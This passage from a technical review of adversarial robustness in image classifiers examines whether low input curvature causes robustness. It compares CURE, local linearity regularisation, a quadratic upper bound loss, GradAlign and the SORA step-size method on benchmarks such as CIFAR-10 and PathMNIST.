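Over a distance of 0.1, an average slope of 19.7 adds 2.0 to the loss, while an average Hessian norm of 6,062 could add up to 30. By the quadratic formula, cutting the Hessian norm by 80% should therefore have helped far more than halving the slope, but it didn't. A likely reason is that the ordinary network's softplus is very sharp, which can make the Hessian at an image huge even though the gradient doesn't keep changing at that rate over a distance of 0.1. If so, the low-curvature design may have removed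 a lot of curvature that hardly affects an attack at this scale. Measuring all seven networks again, using finite differences with a step close to the budget, would settle whether this is the reason.

### Small budgets and mild attacks

The budgets in this experiment are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean budget of 0.1 is a fifth of the 128/255 that Rice and colleagues used on CIFAR. The ordinary network classifies 37.6% of images correctly at this budget, whereas ordinary networks scored 0.0% in the CURE experiments. In the quadratic formula, slope matters more relative to curvature when the budget is small. The weak effect of curvature at 0.1 may therefore not hold at the larger budgets in common use.

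The accuracies in the table were measured with PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The adversarial training was also mild, with three PGD steps and a budget of 0.1. Srinivas and colleagues describe the combined method as performing on par with adversarial training. That is fair at an attack budget of 0.05, where the two are 0.1 points apart, but at 0.2 adversarial training leads by 2.3 points.

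They also claim that low curvature is necessary for robustness to Euclidean attacks. Their proof gives an upper limit on how much the loss can change, based on the slope at the image and the largest normalised curvature anywhere. This shows that a small slope and low curvature are enough to limit the change, but not that they are necessary. For example, a loss that bends sharply downward in every direction is highly curved, but that bending makes the loss harder to raise.

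### Penalising non-linearity across the whole budget

Local linearity regularisation, the method of Qin and colleagues, avoids the problem of scale because it measures bending over the attacker's whole budget. For each training image, it searches for the change $\delta^*$ at which the loss departs most from its straight-line prediction, and then minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\,\big|\delta^{*\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

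Here $\gamma(\varepsilon, x)$ is the local linearity error, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the two penalties. The last term penalises slope directly.

Qin and colleagues found that the linearity term can be enough without the slope term, although on ImageNet the two together worked better. A short argument shows why the first term also controls the slope. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero. If the loss at an image is low and the surface is almost straight across the budget, the surface can't also be steep, because a move in the downhill direction would take the loss below zero. In symbols, every $\delta$ within the budget satisfies

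$$\big|\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big| \le \ell(x) + \gamma(\varepsilon, x),$$

so the loss at any attacked version of the image is at most $2\ell(x) + 2\gamma(\varepsilon, x)$. With a clean loss of 0.1 and a local linearity error of 0.1, the attacked loss can't exceed 0.4. This is below $\log 2$, so no change within the budget alters the label.

Low loss on the clean image and low curvature across the whole attack budget are therefore enough to make a network robust. The results of Srinivas and colleagues don't contradict this, because they measured curvature at the image itself. A network that is confident and correct at an image also can't have a loss that is both straight and steep over the whole budget, so slope and curvature can't vary independently at the scale of the attack.

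The table shows accuracies for a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Qin and colleagues trained all four networks themselves, using softplus activations.

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
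| Local linearity | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weak attack but third under the strongest one. It loses 8.2 points between the two, while the network trained for local linearity loses 3.6. This is what one would expect if strengthening an attack helps it less when the loss is nearly linear.

The result also held up in Croce and Hein's tests. AutoAttack gave 52.84%, against a published 52.81%, and this was the only one of the 49 networks for which it didn't lower the published figure. The same tests gave 53.4% for a network that Rice and colleagues had adversarially trained with early stopping, so training for local linearity roughly matches well-tuned adversarial training.

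Qin and colleagues report that their method reached 47% robust accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and trained five times faster than adversarial training. They tested only 1,000 images, so the margin of error on the accuracy is about 3 points.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of low curvature, because the training also penalises slope and searches for harmful changes to each image, much as adversarial training does. It shows that a network can become robust when its loss is made flat and straight within the perturbation budget, but not how much either property would achieve alone.

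### An upper bound in place of the loss

A newer method changes the loss function of adversarial training and lowers input curvature along the way. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* replaces the loss on the attacked image with an expression that is never smaller. If $f(x)$ is the vector of logits and $\Delta = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ is the change that the attack causes in it, the new loss is

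$$L(f(x)) + \Delta^{\top}\nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac14\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The factor $\tfrac14$ comes from a Hessian with respect to the logits rather than the image. The curvature of cross-entropy in the logits is at most $\tfrac12$, and the quadratic term of a Taylor expansion halves this.

The bound is pessimistic. Suppose a two-class network has logits of 4 and 0 on a clean image, and an attack changes them to 2 and 2. The true loss on the attacked image is 0.69, but the bound is 2.09, almost all of it from the last term. Training with this bound therefore penalizes changes in the logits much more heavily than ordinary adversarial training would.

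The paper reports AutoAttack results for nine training methods with the bound added, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. For ten-step PGD training, robust accuracy rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.2%. For N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds strong noise before the attack, robust accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.0%. Two other methods changed by less than 0.1 points. For FGSM-RS, a one-step method that starts from a random point, robust accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.5% and clean accuracy fell by 13 points. The paper suggests that FGSM-RS often produces poor adversarial examples, so the bound smooths the loss in the wrong places.

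The gains are small compared with an unexplained difference between two of the paper's tables. The second table gives 49.0% for N-FGSM with the same architecture, dataset and budget, nearly 4 points more than the first. The bound helped in both tables, adding 2.3 points in the second. The gain shrinks as the budget grows, from 2.7 points at 4/255 to 0.9 at 16/255.

The paper attributes the gains to a smoother loss surface, and the average top eigenvalue did generally fall. But the new loss penalises any change in the logits, whether from slope or curvature, so the lower eigenvalue could just as well be a by-product as the cause of the gains.

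A larger learning rate may also lower input curvature, without any change to the loss function. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that it leads to weights around which the loss is flatter, and they prove under several assumptions that the expected top eigenvalue of the input Hessian then falls. They used this to make explanations of predictions more stable. A useful further test would be to vary only the learning rate and measure slope, curvature and robust accuracy, because this involves no penalty on slope.

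### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training provides a different kind of evidence because curvature and robustness can change within a few hundred weight updates. In catastrophic overfitting, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Clean accuracy doesn't fall, so you can't detect the problem from clean and FGSM accuracy alone.

This happens because FGSM training computes the loss only at the end of a full step from each image. Training can lower the loss there by flattening the whole region, or by creating a bump in the loss surface close to the image, which the full step passes over. Teymourian and colleagues call the second outcome epsilon overfitting, because the network resists changes of the size used in training but fails on smaller ones. Many of the attacked images then have a lower loss than the originals. Training on them no longer corrects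 the weakness and tends to make the distortion worse, and most one-step methods can't recover after the collapse.

Gradient alignment shows the change early. In the run where PertAlign gave Teymourian and colleagues about 50 batches' warning, gradient alignment began to fall just as early, and three other indicators reacted later. An average over a single batch is enough to detect the collapse because it affects nearly all images at once. Averages work unusually well in this case, since there is no small group of vulnerable images that averaging with a robust majority would obscure.

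Because low gradient alignment is a warning sign of catastrophic overfitting, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for it to the training loss. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting and gave better robustness than other fast methods, including those that add a random step before the attack. They found that those methods can also overfit catastrophically, and that stopping training before this happens leaves the network less robust than it could be.

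This is causal evidence, because changing the curvature of the loss changed robustness, but it supports a narrower claim than the CURE experiment was meant to establish. Low curvature keeps the one-step attack accurate, so the network keeps learning from effective adversarial images. The robustness still comes from the adversarial training, which needs low curvature to work.

GradAlign is meant to be a fast training method, but it is slow because it has to differentiate through a gradient. In the comparison in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, it took 3.0 hours on CIFAR-10 and reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten-step PGD training took 2.3 hours and reached 48.3%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes a related penalty on the gap between the true loss at the attacked image and a linear prediction of that loss.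 It also scales the attack step.

### Adapting the attack to the curvature

SORA, the training method of Teymourian and colleagues, leaves the curvature alone and adjusts the attack to it. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of the attack, $p$ its sign, and $g'$ the gradient after a step of size $\alpha$ along $p$. On a quadratic surface, the loss changes along this direction by

$$\alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12\alpha^2\,p^{\top}Hp,$$

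where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If the surface bends downward along $p$, the loss peaks at some step size and then falls, and a longer step overshoots the peak. The ratio $v = p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1$ compares the slope at the end of the step with the slope at the start. It is 1 on a straight surface, 0 if the step ends exactly at the peak, and negative beyond it. Solving for the peak gives a step size of $\alpha/(1-v)$.

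SORA replaces $\alpha$ in this formula with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at twice the budget. With a budget of 8/255, the step is 16/255 when $v$ is above about 0.68, 10/255 when $v$ is 0.5, and 5/255 when $v$ is 0. Each colour value then moves by a random amount between zero and this step size. The adjustment needs no extra gradients, like PertAlign, because SORA uses a running average of $v$ from earlier batches.

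SORA checks for downward curvature along the attack direction, which spoils the training by making a single long step miss the worst point. This is the opposite of the upward curvature that helps an attacker in the theorem on the smallest harmful change.

Teymourian and colleagues tested the method under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it reached a robust accuracy of 35.5%, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for plain FGSM training. Two other fast methods also stayed robust on PathMNIST, but they needed more time or memory. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, the method reached 18.6%, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM, and its clean accuracy was 8 points higher.

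Removing the curvature-based step size on PathMNIST lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random choice of step for each colour value lowered it by only 0.2 points, although the paper stresses the importance of varied steps. So on this dataset, most of the robustness comes from adapting the step size to curvature.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, SORA used the largest allowed step in all but a few early batches, which means that the surface stayed straight enough for the curvature estimate to have no effect. Any gain there must come from SORA's other features, possibly the size of its changes to the images. The random start and the step together can move a colour value by up to 24/255, three times the budget in the tests, and clamping the step size on PathMNIST cut accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 34.1%.
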